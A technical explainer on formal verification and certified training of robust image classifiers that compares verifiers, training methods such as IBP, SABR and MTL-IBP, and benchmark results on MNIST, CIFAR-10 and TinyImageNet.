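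At VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers marked wrong or unsupported rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. These increases don't necessarily come from bugs, because the tolerance makes the claim slightly stronger. A tool may have correctly proved the original claim even if a counterexample refutes the stronger one. In 2026, the organizers stopped letting such borderline counterexamples overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the boundary still depend on the software that runs the network.

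Verifiers can also contain programming errors, and a false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample. A counterexample takes one forward pass to check, while a claim of robustness may rest on thousands of bounds. SoundnessBench, another VNN-COMP benchmark, tests for such errors using networks with hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. In 2025 all its problems had counterexamples, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. A more thorough solution, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

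In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler and colleagues (2025) verified a Lipschitz certifier itself. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, for the globally robust networks of Leino and colleagues. They also showed that earlier, unverified certifiers could approve predictions that were not robust, and that an attacker could exploit this in some circumstances. One weakness was power iteration, which can underestimate the spectral norm and make certified radii too large.

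Other estimates approach the spectral norm from above, so stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than its spectral norm. For W = diag(2, 0.5), whose spectral norm is 2, the Frobenius norm is 2.06. The spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of W's, so the square root of the Frobenius norm of WᵀW is also an upper bound, and it equals 2.002. The fourth root of the Frobenius norm of (WᵀW)² is 2.000004.

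## Do adversarially trained networks pass verification?

Small adversarially trained networks often pass verification, but those of the size common in benchmarks almost never do. Such a network can withstand AutoAttack on most test images even though a verifier can prove it robust on hardly any of them. The verifier usually runs out of time without finding a counterexample, so a certified accuracy near zero doesn't mean that the network is fragile.

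### The gap between attacks and proofs

The clearest measurements come from CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network standard in research on certified accuracy. De Palma trained it with ten-step PGD and ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images for up to 600 seconds each. Mao and colleagues also trained it with PGD and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. Their verifier certified none of the first ten images on any dataset.

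| Source | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| De Palma | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0% |
| De Palma | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| De Palma | ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0% |
| Mao and colleagues | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 0 of 10 images |
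| Mao and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 0 of 10 images |
| Mao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images |
| Mao and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 of 10 images |

On CIFAR-10, De Palma's network misclassified about 12% of the test images without an attack and another 15% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The verifier certified six of 500 images (1.2%). The remaining 72% or so were unresolved, so true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. For a CNN-7 that Mao and colleagues trained to be easy to verify, this range was 3.3 points wide at the same budget.

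The samples are small, and the first 500 images are not always typical. On ImageNet64, a CNN-7 trained for verifiability was certified on only 5.6% of them, compared with an average of about 14% in the full evaluation. On TinyImageNet, the first 500 seem easier than average. If the true rate on TinyImageNet were 17.4%, all ten images in a sample would fail about 15% of the time, so the two TinyImageNet results are compatible.

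### Most unresolved images are probably robust

For smaller networks, better verifiers have closed much of the gap without changing the networks. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, tested an adversarially trained MNIST network. At ε = 0.1, linear relaxations certified 1% of digits, while a tighter relaxation certified 88%. For a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, the tighter relaxation raised certified accuracy from 6% to 40% at ε = 2/255.

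Their relaxation describes a ReLU with input x and output y by three conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y × (y − x) ≤ 0.

Only y = max(x, 0) satisfies all of the conditions. Like LipSDP, the method combines the conditions for the whole network using non-negative multipliers, so it can account for how neurons vary together. With standard solvers, time grows as n⁶ and memory as n⁴ for n neurons, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 64. Dathathri and colleagues wrote a solver whose memory use grows linearly with n.

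The difference between this 88% success rate and Mao and colleagues' failure on all ten digits at the same budget is almost certainly not due to chance. The verifiers differed, but the larger network is probably the main reason.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, went further on benchmark networks from the same line of work. Their method, BICCOS, reuses results from one branch of the search in others. If it proves the claim for the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off, it adds the constraint z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 to the remaining problem, where z is 1 if a neuron is on and 0 if it is off. It then tries to drop neurons from the constraint, since a shorter one rules out more cases. The table compares BICCOS with two earlier verifiers on three adversarially trained networks. The last column gives the upper bound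 on robust accuracy obtained from attacks.

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | ERAN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A, 0.3 | 44.5% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 2/255 | 41.5% | 45.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 2/255 | 38.0% | 47.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |

On the two CNN-A networks, nearly every image that survived the attacks was provably robust. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) reports a similar result from ℓ2 experiments. PGD with a radius of 1 found no adversarial example for 774 of 1,000 digits. CROWN certified 45 digits, a linear program 209, α,β-CROWN 672 and a semidefinite relaxation 762. Robust accuracy was therefore at least 76.2%, although CROWN alone certified only 4.5%.

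Nobody has shown the same for CNN-7, but verifier failure seems a much more likely explanation than AutoAttack missing adversarial examples for about 7,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### Why the verifier runs out of time

A larger perturbation budget makes more neurons unstable, meaning that a perturbation within the budget can switch them on or off. Suppose a first-layer neuron has an input of 0.3 on the clean image, and the absolute values of its weights sum to 20. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 moves the input by at most 20 × 2/255, or 0.16, so the neuron stays on. A change of 8/255 can move it by 0.63, which is enough to switch the neuron off.

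In the worst case, each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Even 800 allow about 10²⁴¹ on-off patterns. Recomputing every bound in this network can take 10 seconds per case, so De Palma's 600 seconds would allow 60 cases. The paper's shortcut takes 0.3 seconds per case, which would allow 2,000 cases, about enough to try every on-off combination of 11 neurons. Graphics processors handle many cases at once, but a thousandfold speedup would cover only ten more neurons.

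Loose bounds make even more neurons look unstable. Suppose a neuron's input really ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, so it is always on. If the verifier's range is twice as wide, from −0.5 to 3.5, it has to treat the neuron as unstable. The upper line of the linear relaxation then gives 0.875 at an input of 0.5, where the true output is 0.5. The extra 0.375 widens the ranges in the next layer, where more neurons may now appear unstable. Mao and colleagues note that for interval bounds, the error grows exponentially with depth. Linear bounds add less error per layer, but that error still widens the ranges in later layers in the same way.

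Branch and bound doesn't fully correct for loose initial ranges on the hidden neurons. Verifiers usually compute these ranges once, at the start, and reuse them for every case because updating them takes too long. Clip-and-Verify updates them with little computation and cut the number of cases by up to 96%. This shortens the search considerably, but even a 96% cut offsets fewer than five doublings in the number of cases.

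For ℓ2 budgets, the shape of the bounds causes a further loss. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. An ellipsoid fits better at first, but Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, point out that a weight matrix usually tilts it, and that an earlier method then enclosed the tilted ellipsoid in a new one aligned with the coordinate axes. If the matrix stretches some directions far more than others, the new ellipsoid is much too wide in the narrow directions. This is one reason tight ℓ2 verification had mostly worked on Lipschitz-regularized networks. Keeping the tilted shape raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without such regularization.

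Adversarial training makes networks somewhat easier to verify than ordinary training does. In the 2022 ℓ2 experiments, α,β-CROWN certified 87% of the digits for which PGD found no adversarial example on the adversarially trained network at radius 1. On an ordinarily trained network, it certified 58% of such digits at radius 0.5. The likely reason is that fewer neurons switch between active and inactive when the input changes slightly. Mao and colleagues fed 50 noisy copies of each MNIST digit through their networks and found that adversarial training greatly reduced the share of neurons that switched.

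The reduction is not large enough for CNN-7. At ε = 0.1, a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training. Tripling the number of unstable neurons cubes the number of possible on/off patterns, from 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 neurons to 2³⁰⁰ for 300. The adversarial loss depends only on the output at the attacked image, so it doesn't directly penalize neurons for being close to zero, or large internal changes that cancel before the output. An adversarially trained network can therefore be robust for reasons that a layer-by-layer bound doesn't capture.

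### Veriphi's 94%

In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report a result that seems to contradict all this. They verified up to 94% of CIFAR-10 images for a PGD-trained network and concluded that on complex datasets, adversarial training gives higher certification rates than training on interval bounds. They tested 512 random images per radius, with a limit of 60 seconds each.

| ℓ∞ radius | Radius in steps of 1/255 | Verified, ordinary training | Verified, PGD training at 8/255 |
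|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 82% | 94% |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.004 | 1.02 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.006 | 1.53 | 1% | 67% |
| 0.008 | 2.04 | 0% | 58% |

The 94% is for a radius of about a quarter of one pixel step, where even the ordinary network reached 82%. The 58% at radius 0.008 is the figure to compare with De Palma's 1.2%. It comes from a small fully connected network that applies the same layers repeatedly. The paper reports 191,000 parameters for the MNIST version and describes the CIFAR-10 version as similar. The model's Hugging Face page, *TRM CIFAR-10 PGD*, lists 105.8 million, but the paper gives that same figure for a separate aircraft-logistics network, so it may be a copying error. If the network is small, 58% is close to what BICCOS achieved on small convolutional networks and doesn't conflict with the failures on CNN-7.

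The percentages may not be certified accuracies. Veriphi defines an image as verified only if the true class provably scores highest, so 94% verified would require a standard accuracy of at least about 94%. The paper gives no standard accuracy. CNN-7 reaches 78% after PGD training at 8/255, and the top network on RobustBench reaches 93.68%, which a small fully connected network is very unlikely to match. Deshmukh and colleagues may have counted only images that the network classified correctly, or counted all stable predictions, correct or not. If the network classified half the test images correctly and the 58% referred to those images, certified accuracy would be 29%.

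In Veriphi's MNIST results, the share verified for interval-trained networks rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 77% at 0.06. A proof for the larger radius also covers the smaller one, so these numbers can't come from a single network. The columns may mix networks with different training budgets. The conclusion about training methods is also doubtful, because Mao and colleagues certified 56% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255 with interval training, while Veriphi reports none at nearly the same radius.

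### Training for one property and verifying another

A network can also fail verification because it was trained for a different property from the one being verified. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four definitions of robustness and links each to a family of training methods. In these definitions, x̂ is the original input and f is the network's output, and each condition must hold for every x within ε of x̂.

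| Property | Condition | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score | Data augmentation |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct class has probability at least η | Training with logical constraints |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | Adversarial training |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x̂‖ | Lipschitz training |

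Some of these properties imply others:

- Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = ε × L, because no permitted input is further than ε from x̂. The converse fails, since the output can change steeply over a tiny distance and still stay within δ.
- Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above one half. The converse fails here too, because a class can win with a probability of 0.4 if two others have 0.3 each.
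- Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. If the probability of the correct class falls from 51% to 49%, the output has barely moved but the label may flip. If it rises from 51% to 91%, the label stays the same but the output has moved a lot.

The margin connects the last two properties. If the scores change by at most δ in ℓ2 norm and the margin at x̂ is above √2 × δ, the label cannot change. The argument is the same as for the margin certificate.

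Casadio and colleagues' link between adversarial training and standard robustness is questionable. Adversarial training usually uses cross-entropy loss, and keeping the worst case of that loss at or below −log η is equivalent to strong classification robustness. The stability term in TRADES, which ignores the label, matches standard robustness better.

To test the effect of this choice, they trained small networks with 30 hidden neurons on pictures of clothing and German traffic signs. Each training loss included a penalty for violating one property at inputs that PGD found. They then ran Marabou, a verifier from the developers of Reluplex, on 200 test images per dataset with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The columns show the property used in training.

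| Data and property verified | None | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Clothing, standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Clothing, Lipschitz | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, classification | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Traffic signs, standard | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |
| Traffic signs, Lipschitz | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

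Training for standard robustness helped a great deal when Marabou checked standard robustness, but hardly at all when it checked the label. Lipschitz training did best on both, and Casadio and colleagues recommend training for a stronger property than the one to be verified. However, their settings favour Lipschitz training by giving it a stricter target, which may explain some of its advantage. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz training aims to keep the output within 1 of its original value, while standard-robustness training allows a change of 10. They also didn't run a verifier on a network from ordinary adversarial training.

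CNN-7 passed AutoAttack's check on 73% of images and the verifier's on 1.2%. Both checked whether the correct class keeps the highest score, so the gap can't be explained by their testing different properties.

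## How can training make a network easier to verify?

Adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack finds, which may be far below the worst-case loss. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, using the same kind of relaxation that a verifier uses. The relaxation gives a number b for each wrong class, and no permitted change can shrink the correct class's lead over that class below b. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy computed from these numbers:

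log( 1 + Σ exp(−b) ), summed over the wrong classes.

If this loss is below log 2, every b is positive, and the network is provably robust on that image.

### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range for each neuron from layer to layer, is the simplest relaxation to train on. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made it work on networks larger than anyone had verified before. Their loss is

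κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss from the bounds).

Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron h with the value 2 on the clean image and a range from 1 to 3, and the scores are 2h for the correct class and h for the other. Bounding each score separately gives a minimum of 2 for the correct class and a maximum of 3 for the other, so the other class could apparently score higher. Gowal and colleagues subtract the scores before applying the bounds. The difference is h, which is at least 1, so the correct class always scores higher. The loss computed from the bounds is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313 and the ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127. Setting κ = ½ weights them equally, which gives a training loss of 0.220.

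Training on the full budget from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε = 0, where the two losses are equal, and slowly raised ε to its target while lowering κ from 1 to ½. They found the gradual increase in ε necessary. Later work made a shorter schedule possible with an initialization that keeps the ranges from growing with depth at the start of training.

IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, one epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD and two minutes with an earlier method based on linear relaxations.

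Interval bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, but they become tighter when a network is trained on them. On the MNIST networks Gowal and colleagues trained this way, interval bound propagation (IBP) alone certified 91.79% of digits at ε = 0.3, and an exact solver raised this only to 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04%. The difference was larger at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

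### Why the loosest bounds often train best

Training with tighter bounds often gives worse results than training with looser ones, even though tighter bounds are closer to the worst-case loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to two problems with how the bounds respond when the weights change: discontinuity and sensitivity.

CROWN, the linear relaxation, has many discontinuities because it switches the lower line for each ReLU between y = 0 and y = x. It uses y = 0 if the neuron's range extends further below zero than above, and y = x otherwise. When a tiny weight update moves the range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the lower line's value at −1 drops from 0 to −1. The gradient does not account for such jumps, so a training step that should lower the loss may raise it. Another relaxation, DeepZ, is continuous, but its bounds become highly sensitive to small weight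 changes very early in training. IBP only adds, multiplies and clips ranges, so its bounds change continuously.

The evidence for the paradox is mixed at small perturbation budgets. Gowal and colleagues found that the older linear-relaxation method beat IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but did worse in most other settings. A compromise called CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. In the controlled comparison below, it certifies more images than IBP in three of five settings, but 2.7 percentage points fewer on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Researchers have also tried smoothing the loss surface to make tight relaxations easier to train with. Mao and colleagues still consider intervals the most effective choice.

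### Why interval training lowers accuracy

The seven-layer network CNN-7 reaches 91.27% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. With interval bound propagation (IBP), its standard accuracy falls to 67.49% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255, probably mainly because interval bounds rule out many useful combinations of weights.

Suppose one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the two. The result is 2x₁, which changes by at most 2ε if each input changes by at most ε. IBP gives a bound of 4ε because it bounds the two terms separately, without accounting for x₂ canceling. Training on the IBP loss therefore penalizes this network for a sensitivity it doesn't have. Weights whose effects never cancel avoid the penalty, but they can represent fewer functions.

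Propagation tightness is the ratio of the smallest correct range to the IBP range, here one half. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) summarizes earlier work reporting that tightness falls with depth and width in an untrained network, and that IBP training raises it if the network is wide enough. The paper also cites a proof that networks certifiable with intervals are universal approximators, so suitable networks exist in principle, but training may not find them at a practical size.

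Mao and colleagues measured propagation tightness in networks from several certified training methods. At small perturbation budgets, the networks with higher certified accuracy always had lower tightness, and the best had values near zero. Training for tight intervals therefore does more harm than good at these budgets if a stronger verifier checks the finished network. At large budgets, all the networks had much higher tightness, and tightness no longer predicted which would do best.

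IBP also switches many neurons off. That alone can't explain the loss of accuracy, though some researchers had blamed it. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that two newer methods switch off even more neurons than IBP and are more accurate.

### Keeping neurons on or off

A less drastic approach keeps adversarial training and adds a penalty on the network properties that slow the verifier down. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) does this for a mixed-integer solver, which slows down with the number of nonzero weights and even more with the number of unstable neurons.

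Training a network to have fewer nonzero weights can make it easier to verify. On a small adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.1, a solver certified 19% of the first 100 digits, with an hour allowed for each. Adding an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero, raised certified accuracy to 82.17%, with a limit of only two minutes per digit. Setting the remaining tiny weights to exactly zero raised it to 89.13%, and removing ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off raised it to 91.58%. Together, these changes lowered standard accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points.

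They then added a penalty for unstable neurons. If a neuron's input ranges from l to u, the neuron is stable when l and u have the same sign, so that their product is positive. The penalty is

−tanh(1 + u × l).

The penalty is −0.83 for a stable neuron with a range from 0.2 to 1, −0.46 for an unstable one with a range from −0.5 to 1, and almost +1 for one with a range from −2 to 3. The function flattens out at both ends, so training mostly affects neurons that are close to becoming stable. Interval arithmetic is used to compute the bounds of each range, l and u. It can misclassify a stable neuron as unstable but never the reverse, so the penalty covers every unstable neuron.

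A strong penalty cut the number of unstable neurons in an MNIST network by 84% and made the solver run 65 times as fast, but it lowered standard accuracy by one point. Weaker penalties that lowered accuracy by less than half a point made verification 4 to 13 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, verification became only 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast, and accuracy fell further.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Penalty | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
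|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | No | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | No | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

For perturbations of up to 8/255, the penalty nearly tripled certified accuracy, although the network withstood fewer attacks. The share of images left unresolved fell from 24% to 6.5%. The network probably became less robust, but the solver could finish many more proofs within its two-minute limit.

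A more recent penalty, IBP-R, penalizes each unstable neuron by u × |l|, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on its input. This is twice the area between the ReLU and its tightest linear relaxation. De Palma combined IBP-R with adversarial training on CNN-7 and certified 60.84% of CIFAR-10 images against perturbations of up to 2/255, compared with almost none after adversarial training alone.

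### Mixing attacks and bounds

The true worst-case loss lies between the loss an attack finds and the loss interval bound propagation (IBP) computes. Most of the best methods since 2022 train on a loss between these two. De Palma and coauthors call such a loss expressive if adjusting one parameter can move it continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss.

CC-IBP blends the margins. For a bound weight α, it computes

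(1 − α) × (margin under attack) + α × (IBP margin)

and puts the result into the cross-entropy. Suppose the attack leaves a margin of 1.0 and the IBP margin is −3.0. With α = 0.1, the blend is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and training treats the image as correctly classified with a little room to spare. With α = 0.5, the blend is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, and training treats it as misclassified.

MTL-IBP blends the attack loss and the IBP loss instead of the margins. In this two-class example, the attack loss is 0.313 and the IBP loss is 3.049. The next table compares the two methods.

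| Bound weight α | Blended margin | CC-IBP loss | MTL-IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.437 | 0.587 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.313 | 1.681 |
| 1 | −3.0 | 3.049 | 3.049 |

The MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins.

SABR runs an attack, then applies IBP only to a small box around the adversarial example, shifted if necessary to stay within the budget. With a budget of eight pixel steps and a box a tenth as wide, IBP starts with ranges of ±0.8 instead of ±8, so much less error builds up in later layers. The box covers almost none of the permitted images, but it lies where the attack found the highest loss.

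TAPS splits the network into two parts. IBP computes ranges for the signals at the split, and a PGD attack searches those ranges for the values that produce the highest loss. The ranges may include signals that no permitted image can produce, which makes the estimate of the worst-case loss too high, but the attack may also miss the worst signals, which partly offsets this error. STAPS applies the same method to SABR's small box.

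None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound, so a low value doesn't prove robustness, and the trained network must still be checked with a verifier. Their advantage is that the weight of the interval penalty can be adjusted. Melis and colleagues varied this weight, α, between 0.0005 and 0.05 for a similar loss on TinyImageNet. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the bound had too little influence. Even a weight of a few percent or less can matter, because an IBP margin is often much further from zero than an attack margin.

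### Comparing the methods fairly

Papers on certified training usually copied the results of older methods from earlier papers, which had used different schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues put the methods into one library, tuned each of them, and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization. Each table cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent, for CNN-7.

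| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
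| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

Fair tuning removed most of the newer methods' lead over IBP at large perturbation budgets. On MNIST at 0.3, the best of them led IBP by 0.52 points of certified accuracy in previously published results, but by 0.15 points in *CTBENCH*. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points, although MTL-IBP has nearly six points more standard accuracy than IBP. The newer methods are clearly better at smaller budgets, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is about eight points higher than IBP's on both CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet.

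All these networks use ReLUs. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network without them, had a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about five points higher than any network in the table. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was only 56.94%.

The networks also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, each of the six methods left a little over 600 of the 10,000 digits uncertified, and all six left the same 452 uncertified. If the failures were independent, we would expect no such overlap across all six. Mao and colleagues suggest that some inputs are intrinsically hard. The shared architecture and use of intervals may also contribute.

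In *CTBENCH*, certified training sometimes beats PGD training even in accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for example, SABR reaches 36.11% and PGD training 35.93%. The PGD baseline was probably weak, since De Palma's PGD-trained CNN-7 reached 41.62% under AutoAttack.

### Further tuning

Poor tuning remained a problem after *CTBENCH*. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that reporting a single result per method is misleading, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched automatically, with 300 trials for each method on each benchmark, for settings where neither accuracy could rise without the other falling. The table shows one such setting for each method, in the same format as before.

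| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

SABR gained 11.5 points of standard accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, more than most new methods achieve. CROWN-IBP gained nearly nine points of standard accuracy and four of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Part of the improvement for the two older methods came from restoring the gradual shift from ordinary loss to bound loss, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. At 8/255, certified accuracy barely changed, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbation budgets has stalled.

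These figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, test results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They call the practice clearly problematic and conclude that it has inflated earlier results too.

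Timing results show that these networks are easier to verify. Cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change which settings were best. For the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiably trained ones, so De Palma used them as teachers. His method, CC-Dist, is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The teacher is his PGD-trained CNN-7, and the student has the same architecture. The student trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between its features (the inputs to the last layer) and the teacher's.

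The penalty compares the teacher's features on the clean image with a range of student features. For each feature, training does the following:

1. Compute the student's value on the attacked image, and its IBP range over the whole budget.
2. Blend each end of the range with the attacked value, using the same α as the CC-IBP loss.
3. Square the distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the blended range.

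If the teacher's value is 2, the student's attacked value is 1.5 and the IBP range is −1 to 4, then α = 0.1 gives a blended range of 1.25 to 1.75 and a penalty of 0.75², or about 0.56. With α = 1, the penalty would be 3², or 9.

De Palma trained six networks per setting with and without the teacher. The table gives mean accuracies in percent with 95% confidence intervals.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
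|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 69.03 ± 0.31 | 63.51 ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 ± 0.15 | 70.62 ± 0.17 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 ± 0.32 | 36.06 ± 0.42 | 34.89 ± 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 ± 0.25 | 36.40 ± 0.35 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40 | 30.00 ± 0.25 | 26.45 ± 0.24 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 ± 0.21 | 32.30 ± 0.07 | 27.61 ± 0.21 |
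| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41 ± 0.95 | 16.75 ± 0.52 | 13.56 ± 0.15 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 ± 0.94 | 18.35 ± 0.69 | 14.12 ± 0.19 |

The teacher improved all three accuracies, with non-overlapping intervals, in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where only standard accuracy clearly rose. Similar penalties raised the standard accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R by 1.4 to 3.1 points at the smaller perturbation budgets.

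The two kinds of training appear to complement each other when students are compared with teachers. Each cell gives the student's accuracy, then the teacher's, in percent. Certified accuracy is measured on only the first 500 test images.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55 / 88.23 | 70.71 / 73.26 | 64.4 / 1.2 |
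| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13 / 78.16 | 36.80 / 41.62 | 35.8 / 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78 / 47.18 | 32.30 / 34.17 | 32.6 / 17.4 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.17 / 40.30 | 17.87 / 25.34 | 5.6 / 0.0 |

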